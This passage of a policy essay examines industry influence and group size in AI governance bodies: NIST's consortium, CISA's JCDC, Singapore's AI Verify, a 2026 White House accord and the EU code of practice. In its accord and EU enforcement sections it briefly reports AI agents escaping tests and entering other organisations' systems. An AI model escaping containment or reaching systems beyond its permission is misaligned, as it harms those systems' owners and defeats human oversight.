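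Other research gives less cause for worry about business influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies found little sign of a business advantage, and that recent computer analyses of large numbers of comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain. It also describes a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. So NIST thanking Google or Microsoft in a document does not show that either company got what it wanted.

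### What studies of AI policy add

Tran and colleagues collected 40 federal requests for comment on AI from 10 agencies and analysed 2,664 comments, after removing very short ones and mass campaigns. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as companies did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Companies mostly cited websites.

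The result counts against the view that firms dominate by supplying most of the documented evidence. It doesn't address whether they dominate by supplying undocumented information. A developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model may cite nothing and still tell the agency something new. The researchers also didn't measure which comments changed an agency's position.

They did find that 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for about 55 per cent of all citations by commenters of their own work. The 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 companies. A small, prolific think tank can evidently put a lot of its own research in front of officials too. This may be how the Centre for the Governance of AI came to be cited in NIST guidance, which annoyed Senator Cruz.

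Large and small companies also submit different kinds of comments. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examined replies to the request for information that NIST issued under President Biden's executive order. Individuals and civil society groups sent the most comments, though industry sent many too. Small companies' replies often read like sales pitches for products that could help NIST. Larger companies tended to recommend regulation and describe how they evaluated their own systems. A large company could therefore use the same submission to give NIST useful facts about testing and to press for a policy that suited the company.

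Much influence never reaches a public docket, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The interviews took place in January and February 2024, just as the consortium was starting, and none of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influence policy by shaping which problems officials think about (agenda-setting). In 13, they mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and in nine, they mentioned companies withholding information or releasing it selectively.

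Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. When they worried about capture, they mainly feared it would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Winfree's concern when he attacked the AI Safety Institute.

Nearly everything NIST's consortium does is technical. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than officials do. An expert at a British think tank thought that turning a political issue into a technical one sidelines groups with a stake in it. For example, a task group might measure the fairness of an image generator by the diversity of the people it depicts. Members could improve that measure a great deal without ever discussing whether the police should use the system.

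The interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders worried about, but weaker evidence of what companies achieved. The sample was small, the researchers recruited partly through people they knew, and company staff had no chance to give their side. The only comment about NIST was one expert's suggestion that the many industry submissions on its AI Risk Management Framework may have been an attempt to overload officials with information.

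Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked at a wider range of behaviour and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Journalists are more likely to write about a lobbying scandal than an uneventful working group, so the list is useful for knowing what to look for in the consortium but cannot show how common each pattern is there.

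### Why nine groups walked out in 2015

Civil society groups abandoned an earlier set of talks at the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department. In early 2014, the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, began bringing companies and privacy advocates together to agree on voluntary rules for the commercial use of facial recognition. Nine privacy and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, walked out in June 2015.

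The groups had asked that companies be required to get a stranger's consent before using the technology to identify them by name on a public street. They considered this a bare minimum and said that industry participants would not accept even this. The talks continued without the groups and produced a set of voluntary best practices in 2016.

The groups' account comes from the side that lost, but the episode shows that being invited gives a group little influence if the other participants can refuse every proposal that would burden them. Critics later made a similar complaint about developers' access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

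The consortium is better protected against this problem. The NTIA's talks depended on agreement among the participants, whereas NIST can include a recommendation that every company dislikes or leave out one that every charity supports.

The 2015 groups left together and told the press why, which warned everyone that the final text would not have their support. Consortium members now largely lack that power because NIST has limited public statements about the consortium. If charities are losing arguments inside it, the public may learn of it late or not at all. Neither the American Civil Liberties Union nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation was on the February 2024 list, though the list doesn't show whether they had applied.

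### Telling informing from steering

Supporters can reply that companies should have a lot of influence over technical guidance because they know how the systems work. An agency that ignored developers would recommend tests that fail in practice. Wei and colleagues agree that industry participation is often desirable for this reason. Former officials seem to value it too. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 people who had written rules at the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. NIST's Jacob Taylor described the agency in 2023 as "responsible for helping industry understand how to manage the risks" of AI products, which is hard to do without talking to industry.

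The people with the knowledge to shape the guidance also have an interest in its content. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that the dominant technology companies that supply expertise to policymakers "are not disinterested". A company can benefit from this position without lying. For example, it can report truthfully on five tests that would be expensive and leave out a sixth that would be cheap and revealing.

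In principle, one can tell the two apart by looking at what the company gave NIST along with its request. Suppose a draft recommends that developers repeat all safety tests after every update to a model. A developer replies that it updates its model daily, that the tests take a week, and that most updates change nothing the tests measure, and it supplies the records. NIST then recommends repeating the tests only after updates that improve the model's abilities by more than a stated amount. The developer has informed NIST, because another expert could check the records and might well reach the same conclusion.

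If the company calls the recommendation burdensome but sends no records, and NIST still changes "should repeat" to "may consider repeating", it looks like the company is steering the guidance. It would look worse if NIST regularly accepted unsupported requests from large companies while asking charities for evidence.

Researchers could test this by comparing a draft, the comments submitted on it and the next version. For each change, they would record who asked for it, whether the request came with evidence, and whether the new wording was stricter or looser. NIST's guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1, would be a good place to start because they have been through two public drafts and received comments on them.

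The acceptance rate alone would not show how much each group shaped the guidance. Suppose large companies request 100 changes and charities request 20, and NIST accepts 30 per cent from each. The companies would obtain 30 changes and the charities only 6. The equal rate would be evidence against favouritism by NIST's staff, while the unequal totals would show the effect of the companies' extra hours. Favouritism calls for stricter rules on how staff handle comments, but correcting the imbalance in hours might need grants that pay for charities' time, and NIST cannot fund members through a CRADA.

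California has shown that some of the necessary information is easy to publish. A state working group put a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) online in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. The final report summarises the criticisms and explains how the group dealt with them. It does not attribute comments to individuals, so readers can see what changed but not whether a particular company asked for it. NIST could do the same for its task groups without naming anyone, and could add the type of organisation that made each request.

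Comparing drafts would miss any influence that came before the first one. *Ex Parte* (Yackee, 2012), a study of rulemaking, argues that interest groups often have important influence while officials are still gathering information, both by getting subjects onto the agenda and by keeping them off it. Consortium members can work with NIST at this stage. If a developer persuades a task group early on that some danger is too speculative to measure, no draft will mention it, and there will be no deletion to reveal the decision. To make such choices visible, NIST would have to publish the subjects each task group considered and its reasons for dropping any of them.

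## Whether hundreds of members dilute the work

A company finds it easier to shape guidance early if most other members stay quiet. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why they often would. He wrote about shared goods, which everyone in a group can use whether or not they helped make them. Members who work on a shared good spend their own time and money but get only part of the benefit, so they tend to do much less than would be best for the group.

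Suppose a test for dangerous medical advice would cost one member $50,000 in staff time and save the members a total of $1 million. In a group of ten equal members, each would save $100,000, so any of them would gain by writing the test alone. In a group of 290, each would save only about $3,450, so nobody writes the test, even though it would save the group twenty times its cost.

The argument holds only if members are free to do nothing, care mainly about their own gains, and have roughly similar stakes. A single developer that expected more than 5 per cent of the savings would write the test by itself, and Olson thought that in such cases the largest members would carry an unfair share of the burden. In the consortium, that developer would also decide what the test measures, so critics worried about influence may not see its burden as unfair.

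Olson's remedy was a "selective incentive", a reward that only contributors get or a penalty that only shirkers face. The consortium offers contact with NIST's staff and an early look at some drafts, but members mostly get these just for joining. A member that pays its $1,000 and then does nothing useful could probably keep these benefits, because NIST would find it hard to prove that the member had failed to make reasonable efforts.

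Olson's argument gives good reason to expect idle members, but little reason to think that removing them would help. The example fixes the total saving at $1 million, which is wrong for much of what NIST publishes, because one hospital's use of a test doesn't leave less of it for the next. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in 1988 that a larger group can be better at producing goods of this kind, because it is more likely to include a few members with the money and enthusiasm to do the work. Each member may still wait for somebody else to volunteer, but if NIST expelled 260 of them, they could go on waiting and still use its guidance, which is free to everyone.

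### Pairs, fees and idle members

Coordination would be a problem even if every member were eager to work. A body of 290 members contains 41,905 possible pairs, any of which might need to settle a disagreement. Dividing it into five equal groups of 58 leaves 1,653 pairs in each group and 8,265 in total, about 80 per cent fewer, but somebody then has to make sure the groups' results fit together. NIST made a roughly similar division in 2024 but has not published the groups' sizes.

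A group of 58 members is still large. If each member sends one person to a one-hour meeting, everyone gets about a minute to speak. Olson cited research by John James, which found that committees that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that took none averaged 14. A team of seven has 21 possible pairs of members, compared with 1,653 in a group of 58.

Counting pairs exaggerates the difficulty, because members can all deal with NIST instead of with one another. This cuts the number of relationships to 290 but puts the work on NIST's staff. The membership fees, at most $290,000 a year, pay for very little of that work. If a specialist costs NIST $200,000 a year including overheads (an invented but reasonable figure), the fees pay for just under one and a half people. That would cover the light schedule of calls and meetings estimated earlier, which needed one and a quarter full-time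 staff. Putting a full-time specialist in charge of each of the six original task groups would cost $1.2 million a year, about four times what the fees raise. NIST would have to cover the difference from its budget or move staff from other work.

On the same assumptions, one member's fee buys about nine hours of a specialist's time. A member that needs more than nine hours of attention a year and contributes nothing is a net loss.

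Most idle members probably need far less than that, which is the main thing the arithmetic leaves out. In many large groups, a few people do nearly everything while the others read the emails. The consortium's 2025 workshop on monitoring drew 157 people. Even if each represented a different organisation, about 45 per cent of the members stayed away, burdening almost no one.

Idle members add risk when the work is confidential. Suppose each member has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting a secret slip to a rival or a journalist. A developer that describes a failed safety test to ten members runs a 5 per cent risk of a leak. If it tells 290, the risk is about 77 per cent, so it will sensibly keep the result to itself. Members who contribute nothing add as much to that risk as the active ones.

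### How a cyber-defence body coped with growth

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) has had this problem. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, set it up in August 2021 to plan defences with companies and share information about attacks. By May 2024 it had 321 partner organisations, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). That makes it slightly larger than the consortium.

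Industry wanted the JCDC to grow. In June 2022, ten months after it opened, several business and security groups said it needed more "reach and impact", according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Groups Push US to Boost Collaboration on Hacks* (2022). The trade publication Inside Cybersecurity found that some organisations outside the JCDC felt excluded and that one participant wanted "to get more out of it". But by March 2023, an industry witness was warning in written testimony that some members might share less about sensitive issues as the JCDC expanded, according to Nextgov's *Industry reps like CISA's public-private cybersecurity collaborative* (2023). The witness said CISA was already addressing this by keeping direct channels to participants and forming temporary working groups from a subset of members.

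After complaints from some participants, CISA's outside advisers reviewed the JCDC in 2024. They kept hearing that it had been valuable, particularly for exchanging intelligence quickly during Russia's war against Ukraine. They also praised its work on a flaw in Log4j, software that a huge number of other programs use. But they found the membership criteria unclear and wanted CISA to write better ones within 60 days. They thought the JCDC's daily work should centre on actual or possible incidents rather than policy, even though CISA's *JCDC FAQs* already state that it is not a policy forum. They also proposed a "smart Rolodex", a directory of what each member is good at, so that CISA could quickly find the right few for each problem.

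The advisers did not recommend a smaller membership. In its reply, CISA (2024) said it had already taken steps to include members more in day-to-day operations. The review is decent evidence that a body of more than 300 members can do urgent work, though it relies on what people told the advisers and includes no measurements. CISA also commissioned the review, and several of the reviewers worked for companies such as Mastercard and Tenable.

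Expelling members would not have fixed all of the JCDC's confusion, because some of it came from the government. A report by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, blamed bureaucratic problems in the government's approach to cybersecurity for hampering information sharing, according to Livesay (2024), in *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*.

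The JCDC produced a document on AI fairly quickly. CISA ran two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to an attack on an AI system. In January 2025 it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains what companies can report about such attacks and what CISA does with the reports. CISA said about 150 specialists from government and industry contributed through the exercises. The playbook therefore reaches step 3 of the yardstick loosely, as NIST's monitoring report does. It is voluntary, and there is no good public evidence that it changed how companies report incidents.

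The blogger josephtlucas, who took part in a JCDC exercise on AI, wrote in *Thoughts* that it was valuable and that he wanted more of them. But he pointed out that a broad group may include a company's partners, customers, competitors and suppliers all at once. He could imagine working with any of the participants in the right circumstances, but found it hard to define one set of sharing rules for everybody, so he suggested much finer rules about who receives what. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building Regional Cyber Coalitions* proposes that the JCDC admit more people and divide by region, along the lines of CISA's ten regional offices.

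Events since early 2025 are weak evidence about the effect of size, because CISA itself shrank, and the cuts would have hurt a collaborative with 30 members too. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reports that the agency lost roughly a third of its staff and that organisations that used to rely on it looked elsewhere for help. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA has since begun to rehire, adding more than 200 people by late 2026.

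### Singapore's testers work in pairs

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation asks much less of most of its members. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's media and telecommunications regulator, launched it in June 2023. Seven "premier" members, including IMDA itself, Google, IBM and Microsoft, set its direction. More than 60 general members joined at the start, and many more have since.

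The foundation maintains free software for testing AI. Its original toolkit checks whether conventional models, such as those that decide loan applications, are fair and robust, and whether a person can explain their results. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, tests large language models with standard sets of questions and helps people stage attacks on them. Both are open source, so anyone can download, inspect and alter the code without joining the foundation.

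Open-source work suits a large group because a volunteer can fix one part without discussing the rest. The code's public history also records each accepted change and the account that submitted it. A researcher could use that history to estimate how much of the software came from outside members and how much from IMDA's own engineers, which isn't possible with anonymous remarks at a NIST workshop.

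In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA began a pilot that matched individual deployers (organisations using generative AI in a product or service) with individual testing firms. Seventeen deployers and 16 testers took part. There are 528 possible pairs among those 33 organisations, but only about 17 pairs needed to talk. Each tester could concentrate on one real application, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports.

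The organisers published practical lessons that May. Deciding what to test was hard, because general benchmarks are little help in checking whether a summary leaves out something a doctor needs. Suitable test data often did not exist. Testers sometimes had to examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. When they used one language model to grade another, people had to check the grades. IMDA then drew on the pilot to draft a guide to testing such applications.

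The pilot comes closer to step 4 than anything publicly known about the US consortium, because organisations had their working products tested by outsiders under a scheme that a government-convened body arranged. Some of them might have paid for a test anyway. The testers also had a commercial reason to take part, and the pilot covered applications, not the dangers of unreleased frontier models. It also doesn't show that the general members were useful, because the foundation could have matched testers with organisations through a good mailing list.

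### Six companies after the incidents of 2026

The White House turned to six companies for a response to the year's AI incidents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Three of the six had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems they were not supposed to, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The two-page accord creates no new legal duties, but it calls for controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed.

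Five days later, Trump announced a task force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. It first met on 15 October and set up three committees, on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. A separate working group, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, deals with the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

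On 3 December officials met the signatories again and agreed on dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates are more specific than anything in the consortium's general terms. If the companies meet them, and would not have done so without the accord, the accord will have reached step 4 within months.

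The White House's choice to approach six developers directly is weak evidence against large bodies, though a critic could fairly conclude from it that the government had no use for 280 organisations when the matter became urgent. Six signatories are easier to coordinate, since they form only 15 pairs, but the accord also needed promises that only the people in charge of these companies could make. Universities and trade unions can't hire an auditor for OpenAI or make commitments for Anthropic's board. The White House would therefore have had to approach the developers directly even if the consortium had been working well.

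The October practices on incidents, which appeared 17 days after the accord, are a counterexample. Members of the consortium's Task Group 8 gave feedback on them. Whatever its value, that feedback came from a specialised group, and the rest of the membership did not have to agree to anything.

The White House also left CISA, the JCDC's host, off the new task force, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. This omission looks worse for large bodies, because the JCDC's purpose was to respond to incidents. But CISA had lost much of its staff and was out of favour with the president, and either fact would explain the omission better than the number of its partners.

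Six companies may be too few for the next stage of the accord. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the signatories to meet regularly and develop standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Suppose one auditor spends a week trying to make an agent escape from its test environment, while another reads the company's description of the environment. Both could report that the controls work, but a board would learn very different things from the two reports. A common method needs input from people who test systems, people who attack them and people who would suffer from a failure. Most of these people don't work for the six companies, which also have an interest in a cheap audit.

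Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, wants the government to be able to check companies' claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force has promised to consult consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and industry, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust require wider collaboration. NIST already has a contract with many such organisations and a task group on evaluation methods. There is no public sign that the White House has asked either to help with the audits. If the White House never asks, and the companies settle the standards among themselves, that will be a better reason to doubt the consortium's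 usefulness than its absence from the signing ceremony.

### Small teams to write, a large membership to ask

Having hundreds of members is tolerable when a few write and the rest answer questions. The main reason to keep the rest is that some knowledge is rare. If one organisation in fifty has seen a particular failure, a random group of 30 has only a 45 per cent chance of including one of them, while a group of 290 is almost certain to. Thirty members are plenty for a failure that one organisation in five has seen.

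NIST could give each of its six original task groups a drafting team of eight members and consult the other 242. If each of the 242 sent a two-page answer to a list of questions, and a staff member took ten minutes to read and sort each answer, the consultation would take about 40 hours of staff time. That is little enough to repeat several times a year. Developers on a drafting team could describe their failures to seven other members instead of 289, and NIST could give the rest a version without the sensitive details.

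The teams would need a named product, a deadline, and a NIST employee with the authority to settle disputes and keep definitions consistent across teams. A place on a team could also be the selective incentive that membership lacks. NIST would give places and early drafts to members that do the work, and withdraw them from those that stop. This would favour companies with staff to spare, so each team should reserve a couple of places for universities and civil society groups. A lone charity that never got a place would still find it harder to be heard, so NIST would have to let outsiders challenge a draft before it became final.

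NIST has already moved partway toward relying on smaller, selected groups, with Task Group 8 and the hand-picked groups it may set up for national-security research. It could check whether the other 200-odd members are worth consulting by going through its notes on the 2025 monitoring workshops and counting the useful points that came up at the consortium's workshop but not at those for invited experts and officials. If there were hardly any, a few dozen well-chosen people would be enough.

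## The EU code of practice as a test of whether large convenings can bind

The European Commission had 13 independent experts draft its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The code describes how developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding 2024 law. NIST's voluntary guidance is not tied to such a law, so the code is the best available test of whether a large convening can lead to enforced duties.

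The comparison with the US consortium is limited because the code's participants had one text to produce by a legal deadline and then disbanded. They ran no joint experiments, so their experience can't show whether a standing body is worth keeping for confidential talks or shared data. They also knew that a law would apply to developers whatever the code contained, which gave companies more reason than NIST's members have to take part and to fight over the wording. A standing body did grow out of the process, but it is much smaller. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have set up a taskforce, which the Commission's AI Office chairs, to help them apply the code consistently.

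### Thirteen people held the pen

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, called for participants in July 2024 and ran a consultation that drew 427 submissions. The figure of 1,000, which makes the process sound several times larger than the US consortium, seems to count people rather than organisations. Nearly 400 organisations were approved, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart, LobbyControl, published in April 2025.

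The AI Office picked the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, according to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). The group, which included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

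According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants in each round met online in their working groups and could comment there or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also held separate workshops for model developers and briefed the member states' governments. The chairs then decided what to adopt and wrote the next version.

Three drafts of the code came out, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The first drew 354 written submissions and the second drew 336. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

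This was a lot of reading for 13 people. If each of the 354 submissions on the first draft took half an hour, reading them all would have taken 177 hours, and the second draft appeared only five weeks after the first. The drafters could divide the submissions by subject, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that consultants working for the Commission also reviewed or summarised the written comments. Summarising hundreds of comments would have given the consultants some influence over which ones the drafters noticed.

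The participants did not vote, so no group of them could block a sentence. The AI Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. A company could slow the drafting by objecting, but it could not stop the EU from adopting rules. The Commission's earlier expert group on AI ethics had neither of these protections.

### How discrimination moved down the list

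The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the AI Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. One commitment requires their developers to identify the risks they will then assess and reduce. Developers must deal with every risk on a mandatory list, but have much more discretion over the others.

In the second draft, the mandatory list of risks included "large-scale, illegal discrimination", along with dangers such as nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states' governments. Both companies asked, in identical words, for discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change, and developers then had to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and if it was specific to the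 model's most advanced capabilities.

Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise loan applications, and the summaries are consistently less favourable to one ethnic group. Under the second draft, the developer would have had to look for such large-scale discrimination. Under the third, it could reply that it had not foreseen the bank's use, or that older and weaker models had the same fault. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, complained that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

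The papers show that the two companies asked for the change and got it, but not that the drafters made it because the companies asked. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that a model has many uses its developer doesn't know about, so the firms that build products on it should be responsible for uses that infringe human rights. This is a respectable argument, although Corporate Europe Observatory points out that large technology companies had long wanted to shift responsibility in this way. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, or copied from a common source such as a trade association, but not of what persuaded the drafters.

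Civil society groups protested, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission with their concerns. The final code partly reversed the change they objected to. Gilbert + Tobin reports that fundamental rights stayed off the mandatory list, but that developers must also consider a broad set of factors and draw up their own list of other risks that could be systemic. A developer that addresses only the risks on the mandatory list may still fall short of the law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, when enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address.

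The companies did not win every argument. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft's safeguards were much weaker than the first's, with a narrower range of risks and apparently less protection for whistleblowers. But it also found that the third draft made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from independent assessment. Industry bodies objected that these assessments were "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The final code kept the requirement but exempted models similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and developers that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

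The drafters also dropped numerical measures of performance. The second draft included preliminary examples, but by the third draft Oliver and colleagues were telling participants not to expect any in the final version. They had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. A developer can therefore show that it followed a procedure without reaching a set result, which makes the code easier to sign but harder to use against a careless signatory.

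### Who got into the room

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had privileged access to the drafters. The AI Office did openly invite developers to workshops that excluded the other participants. The invitation list reportedly included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

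The other 350 or so organisations took part through the working groups and large plenary meetings. They had to submit questions in advance on an online platform, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Van der Geest said participants could respond to speakers only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up later to find possible allies. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. The organisers held a separate workshop for these groups only after the third draft, and van der Geest said they were told then to expect only minor changes.

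Before the first workshop, the European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that it was holding separate workshops for developers because they are the code's main addressees under the AI Act. The AI Office promised all participants high-level minutes of these discussions. In December 2024, the Commission repeated that promise in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The campaigners' sources said the minutes never reached them.

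This reason justifies talking to developers, who know best which tests are practical, but not making everyone else wait until the third draft for a workshop, or withholding the minutes if that happened. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission, saying that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers.

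The campaigners also objected to the consultants' ties to technology companies. Wavestone, which led the contract, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was already supporting the AI Office. Intellera, the second firm, belonged to Accenture, which works with several of the developers. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. None of the evidence shows that a consultant distorted a summary.

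The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the campaigners' questions before the investigation came out. The two groups said in June 2025 that they were still waiting for a response, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), and they announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman. In the third draft, written before the complaint, the chairs had promised to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. Later in June, before the final text was published, Nemitz and Oueslati alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

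Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of its sources were anonymous, so its account deserves some caution. But the complaint shows an advantage of the European process over the US consortium's more closed one. The chairs published every draft, so anyone could see discrimination move from one list to the other. Participants could also object in public, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out.

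### What a signature changes

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The reason for the lower number is unclear. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Apple was on the invitation list for the developers' workshops but is not among the signatories.

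A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. The Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

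Signing the code and following its measures is one way for a company to show the AI Office that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. A company that hasn't signed must convince the Office that some other method meets the same duties, as xAI must on transparency and copyright. If the Office finds that a company has broken the Act, whether or not it signed, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

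The code creates no new legal duties, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. The AI Office could find that a company had followed every measure and still broken the law. Companies that followed a formal European standard, which may eventually replace the code, would have stronger protection because the law would presume that they complied. Signatories to the code do get less paperwork, and Bertuzzi reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

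Lawyers have begun to treat the code rather like legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the commitment through its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as a court would interpret a statute, and then offers companies a checklist. The need for such a study suggests that the drafters left important details open, but few people would analyse a voluntary text so closely if it had no legal consequences.

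### Questions, but no penalties yet

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand information, test models itself and require a developer to fix problems. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

It first used these powers later that month, probably on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August.

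The Commission sent one set of questions to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The Commission sent a second set, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. A company that ignores a request can expect another and then risks a fine. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies had answered the safety questions by November.

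On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both companies had signed the code, but neither their signatures nor the law had prevented the incidents.

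The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act covers these agents, which escaped during testing, and no court has settled the question. Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the rules don't apply inside a test but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

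Some news reports in October said the Commission was already investigating the two companies, but in November Virkkunen called requests for information the first step and investigations a possible next one. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or any order to change or withdraw a model. The European Union has reached step 5 of the yardstick in law, because the Commission can enforce the duties, but nobody yet knows how firmly it will do so. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers asked for the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check these.

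### What each part contributed

The binding force came from the AI Act. Without it, the same 1,000 participants and 13 drafters would have produced voluntary guidance, much as NIST does. The Act's duties would have applied even if the participants had never been convened, and the Commission could have written the detailed rules alone. Those rules might have been worse, or companies might have been quicker to challenge them, but they would have been just as binding.

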